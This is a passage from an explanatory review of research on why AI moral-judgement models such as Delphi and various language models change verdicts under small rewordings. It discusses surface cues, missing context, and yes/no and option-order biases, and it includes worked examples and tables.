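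In a more interesting pair of examples, BERT-base gave a 97% probability of wrongdoing to a narrator who converted human bodies into atoms for paperclips, but 59% to one who did much the same after being asked to make as many paperclips as possible. The two sentences differ in other ways too, but a similar addition also changed Delphi's verdict. According to AI Weirdness, Delphi called turning the planet into paperclips bad, but okay "if the humans technically asked me to". In everyday life a request often does make an act acceptable, such as taking someone's dog for a walk. Both models seem to have extended this to cases where a request cannot justify the act. Hendrycks and colleagues could not explain such behaviour and called for research into the models' inner workings.

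### Rewordings that misled GPT-3

Two years later, a much larger model, GPT-3, did better than people on the short commonsense scenarios in ETHICS. In *Despite “super-human” performance, current LLMs are unsuited for decisions about ethics*, Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman (2022) gave GPT-3 a new scenario together with 64 labelled examples, most of which shared important words with it. GPT-3 matched the benchmark's label 94.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% for crowdworkers.

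A lead of less than one point does not mean much, because many of the human "errors" were not failures of moral judgement. Albrecht and colleagues attributed 44.2% of the human errors to a different assumption about the situation and 10.9% to clicking the wrong button. GPT-3's errors were stranger, and in 59% of them no crowdworker had disagreed with the label. For example, it classified packing "clothes, gifts, and my dog into the suitcase" as acceptable.

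The researchers then tried to make GPT-3 fail. They published 30 scenarios that it had labelled correctly until they changed the wording, 15 describing wrong acts and 15 describing innocent ones. Some of the changes only added irrelevant information. GPT-3 labelled dropping a sister off at the train station as innocent, but labelled it as wrong when the text said "the no longer abandoned train station". It also labelled kicking a ball across the yard as wrong when the text added that the yard was next to a nuclear waste plant. All ten people who rated the new version of the train station scenario found nothing wrong with it, and eight out of ten found nothing wrong with the new version of the ball scenario.

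Other changes, like the clause about hunger, added a weak reason for a grave act. In one scenario the narrator shoves children into traffic. GPT-3 changed its verdict to "not wrong" when a longer version said that this probably taught them a valuable lesson about road safety. It gave the same verdict on a drunk driver who drove home very slowly and carefully after his friends had told him not to. All ten raters still condemned both acts.

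But not all 30 rewordings are equally good evidence. For 17 of them, at least nine of the ten raters kept the original label, but for six others, at most six raters did. When "I adopted a cat from the animal shelter" became "I wanted the cat, so I took it from the animal shelter", only two raters still thought it innocent. The other eight presumably read it as theft, and GPT-3 may have done no worse than they did. The researchers also wrote the examples by hand to cause errors, so the collection shows that such errors were easy to find but doesn't measure how often typical changes flip the verdict.

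Albrecht and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 responded to words and to the statistics of its training data rather than to the meaning of a scenario. Their evidence from random labels is weaker than their evidence from rewordings. GPT-3 scored 92.5% when the examples in the prompt were labeled correctly and still scored 80.3% when the labels were random, which they take as evidence that it was not reasoning about the prompt. But GPT-3 had already learned a lot about right and wrong from its original training text, and may have needed the examples mainly to see what kind of answer was wanted. A person who understood the task would also be right to ignore random labels.

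They also found signs that size made some errors worse. Among four versions of GPT-3, now an old model, the larger ones were more certain of the wrong label on some scenarios. Overall, larger models did much better. In earlier results, the smallest version scored 57.0% and the largest 85.8%. The comparison also used scenarios that the system had got wrong, and if researchers pick out the largest model's mistakes, smaller models will look better on some of them by chance alone. The result is a reason not to assume that size removes every error of this kind, but it is weak evidence that size causes them.

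### A contrast set for Moral Stories

Albrecht and colleagues mostly made wording changes that were meant to preserve the correct verdict. A fuller test also needs edits that should flip the verdict, because a model that relies on surface cues may not change its verdict in response. In *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, Fitzgerald (2024) made both kinds of edit to Moral Stories, a collection of short narratives also used in the Norm Bank.

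Moral Stories reported a classifier that reached 99.8% accuracy. Fitzgerald used a similar one, based on RoBERTa, which scored 99.55% on 2,000 of the original items. He then edited material from the first 333 stories. In one story a child gives classmates cigarettes, which he changed to candy cigarettes, making the act harmless. He also inserted false hints about the label. A direct hint states the verdict, as in "Sam behaves morally by shooting the man who took his parking space". An indirect hint only suggests a verdict through word choice. Other edits replaced the social norm accompanying each story with a misleading one, or changed the characters' names or genders.

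The results are easier to compare as flip rates. These are approximate, because they assume that the classifier was right about every original story:

| Edit | Items | Accuracy | Flips wanted | Flips observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small change that reverses the correct label | 188 | 51.6% | all | about 52% |
| False direct hint | 227 | 77.1% | none | about 23% |
| False indirect hint | 101 | 59.4% | none | about 41% |
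| Misleading norm | 180 | 98.3% | none | about 2% |
| Changed names or genders | 324 | 100% | none | 0% |

(For the misleading norms, Fitzgerald's abstract gives 98.8% instead of the 98.3% in his detailed results.)

A classifier that ignored these edits would have scored close to zero, because every correct label had changed. This one scored 51.6%, so it responded to about half of the edits, even though the score is close to what guessing would give. It did worst when the edit changed an object, as with the candy cigarettes, where it got only 26% right, though there were just 23 such items. The classifier therefore often kept its verdict when a relevant fact changed, and it also changed its verdict too easily in response to irrelevant hints. A model that weighed reasons but gave a few of them slightly wrong weights would be unlikely to make both mistakes so often.

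The direct hints are the clearest case of a surface cue. The words "behaves morally" are nearly always a reliable sign of the label, but they give no reason for it. Adding them changed the verdict on nearly a quarter of the items. The indirect hints caused more flips but are harder to interpret. Fitzgerald compares throwing away children's clothes with throwing away clothes "that could have gone to impoverished children". He accepts that the longer phrase may describe a different situation, in which giving the clothes away would have been easy. If so, some of those flips may have been justified.

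The last two rows of the table count against the crudest form of the view, that any change of words can confuse the classifier. New names flipped none of its verdicts, whereas changing Lauren to Ruth flipped BERT-base's verdict. The misleading norms also had little effect, although some stated the opposite of the original norm. The classifier seems to have learned to ignore certain parts of the text.

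These results come from one author's edits and one classifier. He chose the changes and decided the correct label after each one, and someone else might have disagreed with some of those choices. With 188 items, chance could move the 51.6% by about seven points in either direction. Delphi is also much larger than the RoBERTa model and trained on a far more varied collection, so these flip rates do not apply to it.

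### Missing data or missing principles

A defender of Delphi could reply that failures on rare inputs only reveal gaps in the training data. Hardly anyone discusses eating babies, so the model had to extrapolate from examples about meals and snacks. If so, the training method is sound, and adding the missing cases should stop the verdicts from flipping.

The reply would be more convincing if Delphi's verdicts followed some general principles as well as individual words. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, looked for such principles by testing Delphi with questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's moral views. They queried version 1.0.4 through the public demo, after the developers had updated it to prevent racist and sexist verdicts. Since Delphi could not answer on a scale from "never" to "always", they rewrote each item as several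 statements or scenarios and combined the results.

Delphi put the most weight on care and fairness, and less on authority, purity and loyalty. It agreed with every item that treated the welfare of all people as equally important, and with none that allowed harming someone for a greater good. It called torturing an innocent person wrong even if this would prevent a bomb from killing hundreds. It also condemned sacrificing one person for the good of others in all eight further stories that offered this choice. Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi had learned a "surprisingly consistent ethical framework", with some exceptions, and that this framework resembled the views of young, liberal, educated Westerners, who had probably written most of the labels.

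The answers about sacrifice matter most for the hunger case. Saving hundreds of lives is a far better reason than being hungry, yet it did not flip the verdict on torture. So Delphi did not approve of every grave act that came with a good purpose. But a model that follows cues could give the same answer if it scored "torturing an innocent person" so low that no added clause could offset it. The worked example would also have produced no flips if both acts had started at −8.

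Other answers seem to depend more on wording. Delphi rejected both the statement that an action can never be wrong if it follows society's traditions and the statement that such an action may be wrong, although one of them must be true. Its support for the claim that an action in accordance with the scriptures can never be wrong was 10 out of 10, but its support for the same claim about religious traditions was only 3.5. It also judged 11 of 16 breaches of mere convention to be wrong, including putting ketchup on a chicken Caesar salad.

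Delphi classified pulling a switch to divert a runaway streetcar from five workers towards one as acceptable, but not pushing a large man off a bridge to stop it. Fraser and colleagues suggest that this may be because "push him" sounds more violent. This is weaker evidence of a surface cue, because people also find pushing the man less acceptable.

Their method also limits how much the consistent pattern can show. They combined several versions of each item because Delphi was sensitive to wording, and averaging hides that sensitivity. A model can favour care and fairness on average and still give absurd verdicts on particular phrases. The averages may themselves come from surface cues, if words for cruelty and unfairness nearly always appear in negatively labelled examples in the Norm Bank.

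The missing-data reply and the surface-cue view are close, because a classifier can keep using a shortcut only where the data does not rule it out. But they predict different results on new examples. Suppose the developers added a few hundred phrases in which a weak reason accompanies a grave act, all labeled "wrong". If Delphi only lacked data, it should also improve on acts and reasons missing from the new phrases. If it learns one cue at a time, it would stop excusing murder "if I really want to" but still excuse arson "if the photos would look amazing".

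Another way to settle the matter would be to trace the hunger flip to the training data. Albrecht and colleagues, Fraser and colleagues, and Fitzgerald all worked from inputs and outputs, and none of them links that reply to particular training phrases or counts the permissive "if" clauses in the Norm Bank. Someone with access to the data could count how often crowdworkers approved of acts with "if you are hungry" or "if you want to", separating minor acts from grave ones. If grave acts were almost entirely missing, the worked example would be a plausible explanation. A stronger check would be to retrain Delphi without the harmless phrases about hunger and see whether it still approved of eating babies.

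## The view that a short phrase has no single right verdict

In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, the peer-reviewed version of their response to the Delphi paper, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue that a few words rarely describe a situation well enough for anyone to judge it, and that adding up many such judgements does not produce an ethics. They do not assume that we know the right verdict, which we would need to know to call a flip a mistake. People who think Delphi weighs reasons badly do assume this, as do those who think it follows surface cues.

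### What a snippet leaves out

A Delphi input often describes a situation in very little detail. In "stealing money if you are bored", an example from Talat and colleagues, the thief is an unspecified "you", and the victim and the amount are missing. Some phrases don't even make clear what happened. In "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", which comes from the Delphi paper, the cheeseburger could be the weapon or something the victim has.

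Longer descriptions might not solve the problem, because it may be impossible to say in advance which facts a judgement needs. Talat and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently when they acted in virtual reality than when they read about the same choices.

The question can be as unclear as the situation. "Should I do my homework?" may be about what you want, what would serve your goals or what the rules require, and Talat and colleagues count only the last as a possible ethical question. They make the related complaint that some of Delphi's training labels are medical or religious advice, not moral judgements. A tester can remove some of the confusion by naming the kind of judgement wanted. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) does this with 14 open models, comparing prompts that end in "is morally" with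 the same prompts ending in "is".

In *ClarifyDelphi*, Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022) showed crowdworkers 6,425 short situations and asked what they would want to know before advising a colleague. Five people wrote a question about each situation, and two or more of them wrote exactly the same question for only 10% of the situations. For "tipping people decently", one worker asked what the people had done and another asked whether the tipper could afford it. But three of the five questions about tipping concerned the quality of the service, so readers may agree about the main missing detail more often than the 10% suggests, since that figure counts only identical wording.

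### How a missing fact can cause a flip

A reader who has to judge a bare phrase fills in a likely situation. An added clause can change the verdict by changing the situation the reader imagines, even if the reader's moral views stay the same. Suppose that a share w of readers imagine situation k, and that a share a of people would accept the act in that situation. Overall acceptance of the phrase is then the sum of w × a over all the situations that fit it. In this invented example, everyone accepts surgery, nobody accepts an attack or killing a baby for food, and 40% accept eating a baby that has already died in a famine:

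| Phrase | Readers' assumptions | Overall acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting someone open | 95% attack, 5% surgery | 5% |
| Cutting someone open in an operating theatre | 1% attack, 99% surgery | 99% |
| Eating babies | 99% killing for food, 1% famine | 0.4% |
| Eating babies if you are really, really hungry | 80% killing for food, 20% famine | 8% |

The clause about the operating theatre reasonably flips the verdict, because almost every reader now imagines a surgeon. The hunger clause makes readers more likely to imagine the famine, but it can't flip the verdict, because overall acceptance would reach only 40% even if every reader did so. If acceptance in a famine were higher, perhaps 60%, more than five in six readers would still have to imagine the famine before overall acceptance passed half. "Really, really hungry" doesn't suggest a famine that strongly, since people say it before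 dinner, and readers would have to supply both the famine and the baby's death themselves.

Under this view, a flipped verdict is justified only if most people would accept the act in some situation that fits the phrase, and the added clause makes readers likely to imagine that situation. Many everyday phrases meet this test. Whether it is wrong to ignore a call depends on who is calling and why, so a verdict without that context is a guess about the usual case. Even with the clear-cut scenarios in ETHICS, many of the crowdworkers' disagreements with the labels came from different assumptions about the situation.

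Several of Delphi's errors can't be explained by readers imagining different situations. Jiang and colleagues report that the model called torturing a cat "in secret" cruel but torturing one "if others don't see it" "okay", though both phrases describe much the same situation. The model also accepted practising drums at 12:00pm and 12:15pm but called it rude at 12:30pm. Another error involved genocide "if it makes everyone happy". A careful reader would reject that condition as impossible, because "everyone" includes the victims, rather than look for a situation that satisfied it.

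### Whether the verdicts describe or prescribe

Talat and colleagues also object to averaging people's opinions, so supplying the missing facts would not satisfy them. They argue that a model like Delphi can at best reproduce what a poll of the people behind its training data would have found at the time. Averaging can work when anyone can check the answer. In a famous contest to guess the weight of an ox, the mean guess was very close to the true weight. Talat and colleagues think it is a mistake to treat morality the same way. Many people once defended slavery, and in parts of Europe a majority still hold prejudices against Roma people. A model that learned the average view could learn these prejudices.

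Jiang and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from a similar comparison. The average of many guesses at the number of marbles in a jar can be close to the truth, and they suggest that the same might hold for moral judgements if there are objective moral truths. They take no position on whether such truths exist. But averaging removes only the errors that people don't share. If every guess contains the same bias b and an independent random error with variance σ², the mean of n guesses has an expected squared error of b² + σ²/n. More annotators reduce only the second term. Jiang and colleagues make much the same point when they say that a model trained on crowdsourced judgements can pick up the crowd's shared prejudices, and that principles of justice should help to correct it.

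The two groups disagree more sharply about what Delphi does when it gives a verdict. Jiang and colleagues distinguish "people think abandoning babies is bad", a fact about opinion, from "abandoning babies is bad", a moral claim. They say Delphi makes claims of the first kind. They compare it to the World Values Survey, which has asked thousands of people about their moral views since 1981 without telling anyone to adopt the majority's. Talat and colleagues reply that moral judgements are claims about how things ought to be, so a system that produces them creates and reinforces norms whatever its builders intend.

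The comparison with a survey fits Delphi's training better than its replies. A survey reports what share of people in a named country hold a view, whereas Delphi's replies, such as "it's wrong", named no population and gave no percentage. A disclaimer on the page helps, but the verdict still reads as a moral claim. Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi as a guide for software that writes stories, and other researchers have used it to steer game-playing agents towards accepted behaviour. Talat and colleagues are right that these uses turn a prediction about opinion into a rule, even if the developers are right about what the model learned.

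The developers also have an ethical reason for training on examples. People have not agreed on general moral principles, so scientists who wrote such principles into a model would be imposing their own. Jiang and colleagues take their method from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 collecting many people's judgements about particular cases and looking for patterns they share. This reduces the researchers' influence, but they still make moral choices, though easily defended ones, when they select examples and tests. For instance, they included Social Bias Frames partly to reduce racism and sexism. They also tested Delphi against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and admit that this excludes the views of anyone who supports slavery.

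Talat and colleagues also argue that a description of people's opinions can be expected to contain conflicting judgements, but a single system of ethics can't contain them all. Jiang and colleagues answer that moral philosophers usually begin with conflicting intuitions, then adjust their judgements and principles until the two fit together, a method called *reflective equilibrium*. Somebody using this method would notice that "genocide is wrong" and "genocide is okay if it creates jobs" conflict, and would drop the second. This is a good reply to the claim that inconsistent data are useless, but the developers concede that Delphi doesn't work this way, and it has no specific mechanism for keeping its verdicts consistent.

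Delphi's verdict of "okay" on eating babies was wrong on either side's account. It was a terrible prescription if Delphi prescribes, and a false description if Delphi only describes its annotators' opinions, as anyone could confirm by asking them.

### Asking before judging

If a phrase leaves out a fact that would decide the verdict, the obvious remedy is to ask for it. Pyatkin and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on Delphi, built ClarifyDelphi to do this. It gives Delphi's initial verdict with a question, then adds the user's answer to the phrase and has Delphi judge again, for up to three rounds.

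The system learned which questions to ask by trial and error. For each situation, one model wrote a question and another invented two answers, one meant to strengthen the default verdict and one to weaken it. A third model worked each answer into the original phrase. Delphi gave the probabilities of "bad", "ok" and "good" for each new phrase, and the training procedure gave the question a larger reward the more these probabilities differed between the two phrases.

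The measure of distance was the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two sets of probabilities and M is their average, it equals ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where each sum runs over the three verdicts. With logarithms to base 2, it ranges from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with no overlap. For example, "offering someone a cup of coffee" might prompt the question "Who did you offer it to?" If Delphi gave 5% bad, 15% ok and 80% good for a colleague, but 85% bad, 10% ok and 5% good for a toddler, the divergence would be about 0.60. If the answer to "When did you offer it?" only changed the probabilities from 5% bad, 35% ok and 60% good to 5%, 40% and 55%, the divergence would be about 0.002, so training would favour the first question.

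Crowdworkers evaluated the questions by first judging a situation, then saying whether they could think of an answer that would support their verdict and one that would flip it. They could think of both for 44% of ClarifyDelphi's questions, compared with 37% for a system that always asked why and 34% for the question generator without the reward training. They could think of an answer that would flip their verdict for 47% of ClarifyDelphi's questions. So in about half of the cases, people could not think of a fact that would change their verdict, even when the question was chosen to expose a decisive gap. A different question might have helped them think of one, but the result suggests that many short phrases have a default verdict that is fairly hard to overturn.

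Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that the reward's reliance on Delphi's own verdicts is a weakness. A simpler method, which wrote many questions and picked the one with the greatest divergence, flipped Delphi's verdict with 33% of the answers, compared with 25% for ClarifyDelphi. But crowdworkers could think of both kinds of answer for only 35% of the simpler method's questions, so the questions that most changed Delphi's verdicts were not always the best at changing people's judgments.

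Asking for more context could even make a verdict worse. Suppose Delphi condemns eating babies, and the system asks why the person did it. If the person answers that they were really, really hungry and the system adds this to the phrase, Delphi changes its verdict to "okay". A question helps only if the model can weigh the answer. The system should also ask only when a plausible answer could justify a different verdict, and none could for eating babies.

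General chat models can ask questions too, but they often don't. Researchers at Meta built *AbstentionBench* (2025) to test whether models hold back when a question has no direct answer. A reply passes if it expresses real uncertainty or points out a problem with the question. A moral question about a bare phrase can easily be both underspecified and subjective. According to *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025), the Meta group found that models held back least often on these two kinds of question, and that they often invent missing context.

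*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), a paper on people who represent themselves in legal matters, cites similar results. In one 2025 study, models assumed the missing facts without saying so and answered 41.1% of the time. In the Meta group's tests, extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at withholding an answer, by 24% on average. Other kinds of training can help. *EARS* (2026) describes Learning to Clarify, which trains models to ask about a user's intent when they would otherwise guess, and Abstain-R1, which rewards them for withholding an answer and asking a useful follow-up question. Neither method is specific to moral questions, where asking too often would also be a fault.

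A test's format can also leave a model no way to answer that details are missing. One prompt in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) allows only "It's good", "It's wrong" or "It's acceptable". Another, based on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", includes the label INFO for posts that lack the details needed for a judgement. Delphi had no such label, although much of its data came from the same forum, and its "discretionary" class was not meant for missing details.

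### Predicting a verdict and reasoning to one

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) argue that tests of moral classifiers often confuse predicting people's verdicts with reasoning well about a case. They draw an analogy with arithmetic, where many people believe that division always makes a number smaller, so some will say that 8 divided by ½ is 4. A system that answered 4 would correctly predict what those people say, but the correct answer is 16.

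The distinction between predicting people's verdicts and reasoning about morality explains why a high score against crowdworkers' labels doesn't show that a model can reason about morality. It doesn't explain why Delphi changed its verdict on eating babies when a clause about hunger was added. A perfect predictor of people's verdicts would have condemned the act with or without the clause, so Delphi failed at prediction too. The comparison with arithmetic is also imperfect, because mathematicians have an agreed way to check a sum, while grading moral reasoning requires some other standard.

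Kilov and colleagues gave six language models and a group of ordinary people the same moral scenarios, and asked both to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, give reasons, reach a judgement and name any further information they would want. Hundreds of other people then compared the answers in pairs. This method assesses more than the verdict, but its standard is still popular opinion about the quality of the reasoning. In a second experiment, the raters did not significantly prefer professional philosophers' answers to those of ordinary people. Ordinary people may reason as well as philosophers about everyday cases, or the raters may have been unable to recognise expertise.

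Four of the six models were better than people at naming missing information when the scenarios came from published datasets. The advantage was small. The largest estimate, 0.22 on a log-odds scale, means raters would prefer the model's answer about 55% of the time. With newly written scenarios, only Gemini 1.5 Flash did significantly better than people. All six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old. The researchers asked the models directly what else they would want to know, so the results don't show whether any would have asked unprompted before giving a verdict.

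## The view that many flips come from how the question is asked

On this view, many flips come from habits of answering that have little to do with the act. A model's answer can change with the question even when its judgement of the act does not. Someone who disapproves of reading a friend's diary will answer "no" to "Do you approve?" and "yes" to "Do you oppose?" without having changed their mind. A moral classifier may answer "no" to both, so a tester would conclude from the first question alone that it condemns the act, and from the second alone that it has no objection.

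In a question that ends with "Answer yes or no", the word "no" gives a verdict, but a model may also favour it because it is a common reply in the training text or the last option printed. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models leaned towards "no" in English, German and Polish, whether it meant agreement or disagreement. PsyPost describes a similar lean in a study of moral dilemmas by Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), where rephrasing a question could reverse a model's advice. According to Columbia Business School, Brucks and Toubia found that models favoured the first option in a list, regardless of its label. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* reports that models judged value statements differently when they had to choose between two answers than when they could use a scale.

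### Asking about one act in four ways

*Crossed symmetrization* is a way to remove such habits from the result. The tester reverses every factor that logically should not matter and asks the question in every combination, so that each habit favours the act in exactly half of the forms. The simplest version reverses the polarity of the question (approve or oppose) and the order of the options. Suppose a tester asks an imaginary model many times about "stealing bread if you are really hungry":

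| Question | Options | Answer that favours the act | Replies that favour the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you approve? | yes or no | yes, printed first | 35% |
| Do you approve? | no or yes | yes, printed last | 45% |
| Do you oppose? | yes or no | no, printed last | 85% |
| Do you oppose? | no or yes | no, printed first | 75% |

The average, 60%, is the best estimate of the judgement, because the answer that favours the act is "yes" in two forms and "no" in the other two, and it comes first in two and last in two. We can also measure the model's habits from the same four numbers. Replies favour the act 40% of the time when that takes a "yes" and 80% when it takes a "no", so the model leans towards "no" by 40 points. They favour it 55% of the time when the favourable answer comes first and 65% when it comes last, so the model leans towards the last option by 10 points.

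A tester who used only the top row would report that the model condemns the theft, while the third row alone suggests clear approval. The two rows differ by 50 points, but comparing them can't show why, because the word and its position change together. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes presenting both orders as standard practice, but this cancels only the effect of position. The full average also relies on the assumption that each habit is equally strong in every form.

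### What the crossed questions found

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, applied this method to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Most ran with several settings for step-by-step reasoning, making 23 configurations, and the study used 1.35 million calls. The text of the 20 dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted suicide and the killing of a tyrant, stayed the same. The main pairs of questions differed only in using the word "approve" or "oppose". Huang also replaced "yes" and "no" with arbitrary labels, so that "A" might stand for yes and "B" for no. Separately, the models rated the acceptability of each course of action on numerical scales and described in their own words what they would do.

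Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off had the largest bias. On a scale from −1 (always answers "no") to 1 (always answers "yes"), it scored −0.91 with the options in their usual order. Based on the crossed questions, −0.70 of this came from the word "no" and −0.21 from its position as the last option. Only 43% of the planned sets of matched questions produced a readable answer in every form, so these numbers come from incomplete data. The position effect was also in the opposite direction to the one Brucks and Toubia reported, so a tester cannot apply one standard correction to all models.

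Results for GPT-5.6 Luna show why it helps to replace the words as well. With reasoning off, the model scored only −0.08 on the ordinary comparison between "approve" and "oppose", which alone would make it look nearly unbiased. When letters replaced the words, it leaned by 0.42 towards whichever letter stood for yes. In the ordinary comparison, other habits had apparently offset this lean towards "yes" as a verdict. But this result depends on how the tester reverses the question. When Huang rewrote the whole question instead of changing one verb, the lean shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero.

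"Approve" and "oppose" are not perfect opposites, so someone with no opinion can honestly answer "no" to both questions. A model that does the same may be undecided rather than biased. Huang gives three reasons to doubt that indecision explains the lean towards "no". When models could answer freely, they committed to a course of action in 97.5% of replies. The lean largely disappeared when arbitrary labels replaced "yes" and "no", though a neutral model should be just as neutral when the answers are letters. And two configurations that were close to undecided on nearly every dilemma had very different word effects, −0.70 and −0.03.

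More reasoning reduced some of these effects but did not remove them all. Sonnet 4.5's bias moved 0.70 closer to zero. At Claude Sonnet 4.6's maximum setting, its preference for the last option shrank from −0.13 to −0.02, but its preference for a particular word remained. Luna's bias towards the "yes" letter fell from 0.42 to 0.22, while its score on the ordinary comparison hardly changed. GPT-5.4 mini had almost no bias without reasoning, but a little reasoning introduced one of 0.19.

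Instead of asking for a coded answer, Huang has the model state its decision in a sentence, which a second model classifies. Judge models from two families classified the replies separately. They never assigned opposite decisions to any of the 22,471 replies that both considered decisive, and their 159 disagreements were all about whether a reply was decisive. In the median configuration, these decisions correlated at 0.87 with the model's numerical ratings. This is good evidence for the view, because it suggests that the models had fairly steady leanings that the yes/no answers didn't accurately reflect. It doesn't show that the leanings were morally sound, and steadiness across 20 familiar dilemmas may not extend to new ones.

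### Why close calls flip most

The form of the question affected Huang's numerical ratings far more than randomness did. In the median configuration, variation between repeats of the same question accounted for about a tenth of the differences between forms. For yes/no answers, the form had the greatest effect when the model was nearly undecided.

Huang describes the yes/no pattern with the same S-shaped curve used in the worked example about surface cues. Let θ be the model's own rating of a course of action, from −1 for strong rejection to 1 for strong support. Let m be the pull of a word or position on the same scale, and let s measure how gradually the model shifts from rejection to acceptance as θ rises. The probability of a favourable answer is 1/(1 + e^(−(θ + m)/s)) in one form of the question and 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − m)/s)) in the reversed form.

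With m and s both at 0.2, a model that is exactly undecided (θ = 0) gives a favourable answer 73% of the time in one form of the question and 27% in the other. If θ is −0.8, the figures are about 5% and 1%, so the most probable verdict is the same in both forms. The habit is equally strong in both cases, but it can reverse the verdict only in the first case.

A test of obvious cases can therefore miss a tendency that would change verdicts in harder ones, and a test of dilemmas will produce more flips than ordinary use. The case in which BERT-base changed its verdict when "Lauren" became "Ruth" was a near tie. Mass murder ought to be far from a tie, so the way a question is asked should rarely decide the verdict on it.

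### Small edits to the Moral Machine

In the Moral Machine dilemmas, a driverless car's brakes fail and someone must choose which of two groups dies. Takemoto (2024) put these dilemmas to language models and concluded that they broadly shared people's preferences, such as saving humans before pets and more lives rather than fewer. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated the work and found a flaw in the design. "Case 1" saved the larger group about 75% of the time in scenarios that set a larger group against a smaller one, and saved the pets about as often in scenarios that set humans against pets. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore seem to favor larger groups and to prefer pets to people.

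Oh and Demberg balanced the cases and tested four open models with 16 prompts that all asked for the same decision. Some prompts reversed the labels or the order of the cases. Others put different punctuation between the instructions and the cases, turned an instruction into a question, or asked which case was better "for you" instead of "for autonomous driving". Another told the model never to start its response with "I", to discourage replies such as "I cannot choose". Each version appeared once with the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" and once with "(A)" and "(B)". The table gives the average share of answers that differed from those to the original prompt:

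| Model | Changed, "Case" labels | Changed, letter labels | Same answer to all 16 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa2-7B-chat | 48% | 58% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 20% | 41% | 0.01% |
| LLaMa3-8B-Instruct | 34% | 42% | 1.3% |
| LLaMa3.1-70B-Instruct | 16% | 25% | 12.6% |

Some edits had much larger effects. LLaMa2 changed 97% of its valid answers when the prompt labeled the cases with letters and banned replies starting with "I". It went from mostly choosing "Case 1" to always choosing "(B)". Mistral changed 78% of its answers when the two cases swapped places but only 10% when just the labels were swapped, so it seems to have chosen largely by position.

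Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier findings about the moral judgements of language models "cannot be upheld", because a researcher could find opposite preferences in the same model, on the same dilemmas, just by changing the labels. This is a strong objection to any claim about a model's values that relies on a single prompt. The unbalanced cases make Takemoto's results even harder to defend.

Oh and Demberg also infer that the models cannot reason about moral dilemmas, but this is less well supported. The largest model was consistent on only 12.6% of items, but a single changed answer across 16 prompts was enough to count an item as inconsistent. If each edit had flipped answers independently and at random, at the measured rates, only about 2% of items would have stayed consistent. The flips must therefore have clustered on certain dilemmas, as they would if the model had a firm view on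 some and was nearly undecided on others. It was most consistent about saving more lives and about saving humans rather than pets. When one case killed people and the other killed nobody, it chose correctly almost every time.

The models are also more than two years old. They ran with some randomness, so part of the change may be variation between runs. One model, LLaMa2-13B-chat, mostly replied that it could not choose. Oh and Demberg consider this the best response to such dilemmas, but they left the model out because it gave so few valid answers.

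The same difficulty arises with everyday disputes. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports that different protocols for asking a model to judge these disputes can lead to different verdicts.

### Low scores that partly came from the format

The format can also make a model look worse at moral reasoning than it is. In a preliminary experiment described in the blog report *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) had twelve models reconstruct arguments from encyclopedia articles on ethical theories, recovering either the conclusion from the premises or the premises from the conclusion. Their scores were mediocre, between 0.39 and 0.51 out of 1.

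The score, F1, equals 2PR/(P + R), where precision (P) is the share of a model's claims that match the reference answer and recall (R) is the share of the reference answer that the model recovers. A model that lists four possible conclusions, one of them correct, has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.25, so it scores 0.4. Listing only the correct one would score 1. The prompt was to list all conclusions that the premises supported, and models often listed three to six.

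In follow-up tests on five models, a short explanation of what counts as an argument raised three models' scores by 0.07 to 0.11 in one version of the task. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to find raised its score on those questions from 0.51 to 0.66. Asking for only the most likely conclusion helped GPT-5.1 but cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's score to 0.20. Giving all five models the same improved instructions raised their average score from 0.51 to 0.58.

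Kierans and colleagues conclude that output format and task framing caused much of the low scoring. Explaining the task gives cleaner evidence of this than supplying the number of premises, which is part of the answer and would help any model. The experiment has other weaknesses. One person checked the reference answers, the model that graded the replies agreed only moderately with human grades, and no people took the test for comparison. The experiment also asked for arguments rather than verdicts, so it supports the general warning about format but does not measure flips.

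### When the question stays the same

Format alone cannot explain the hunger case. Delphi's users typed both phrases into the same box, and the model returned both verdicts in the same form. If Delphi merely tended to answer "okay", it should have given that answer for "eating babies" too. Only the clause changed, so it must have contributed to the flip.

A habit could still have made the flip easier. In Huang's formula, suppose a habit always pushes a model towards approval by 0.2. A clause that raises θ from −0.3 to −0.1 will flip the verdict, though without the habit the model would still have leaned towards "wrong". This could happen with minor offences. But if eating babies starts near −1, as it should, the clause has to raise θ by about 0.8 to flip the verdict, even with the habit. A clause about hunger should not raise θ nearly that much, and the habit does not explain why it would.

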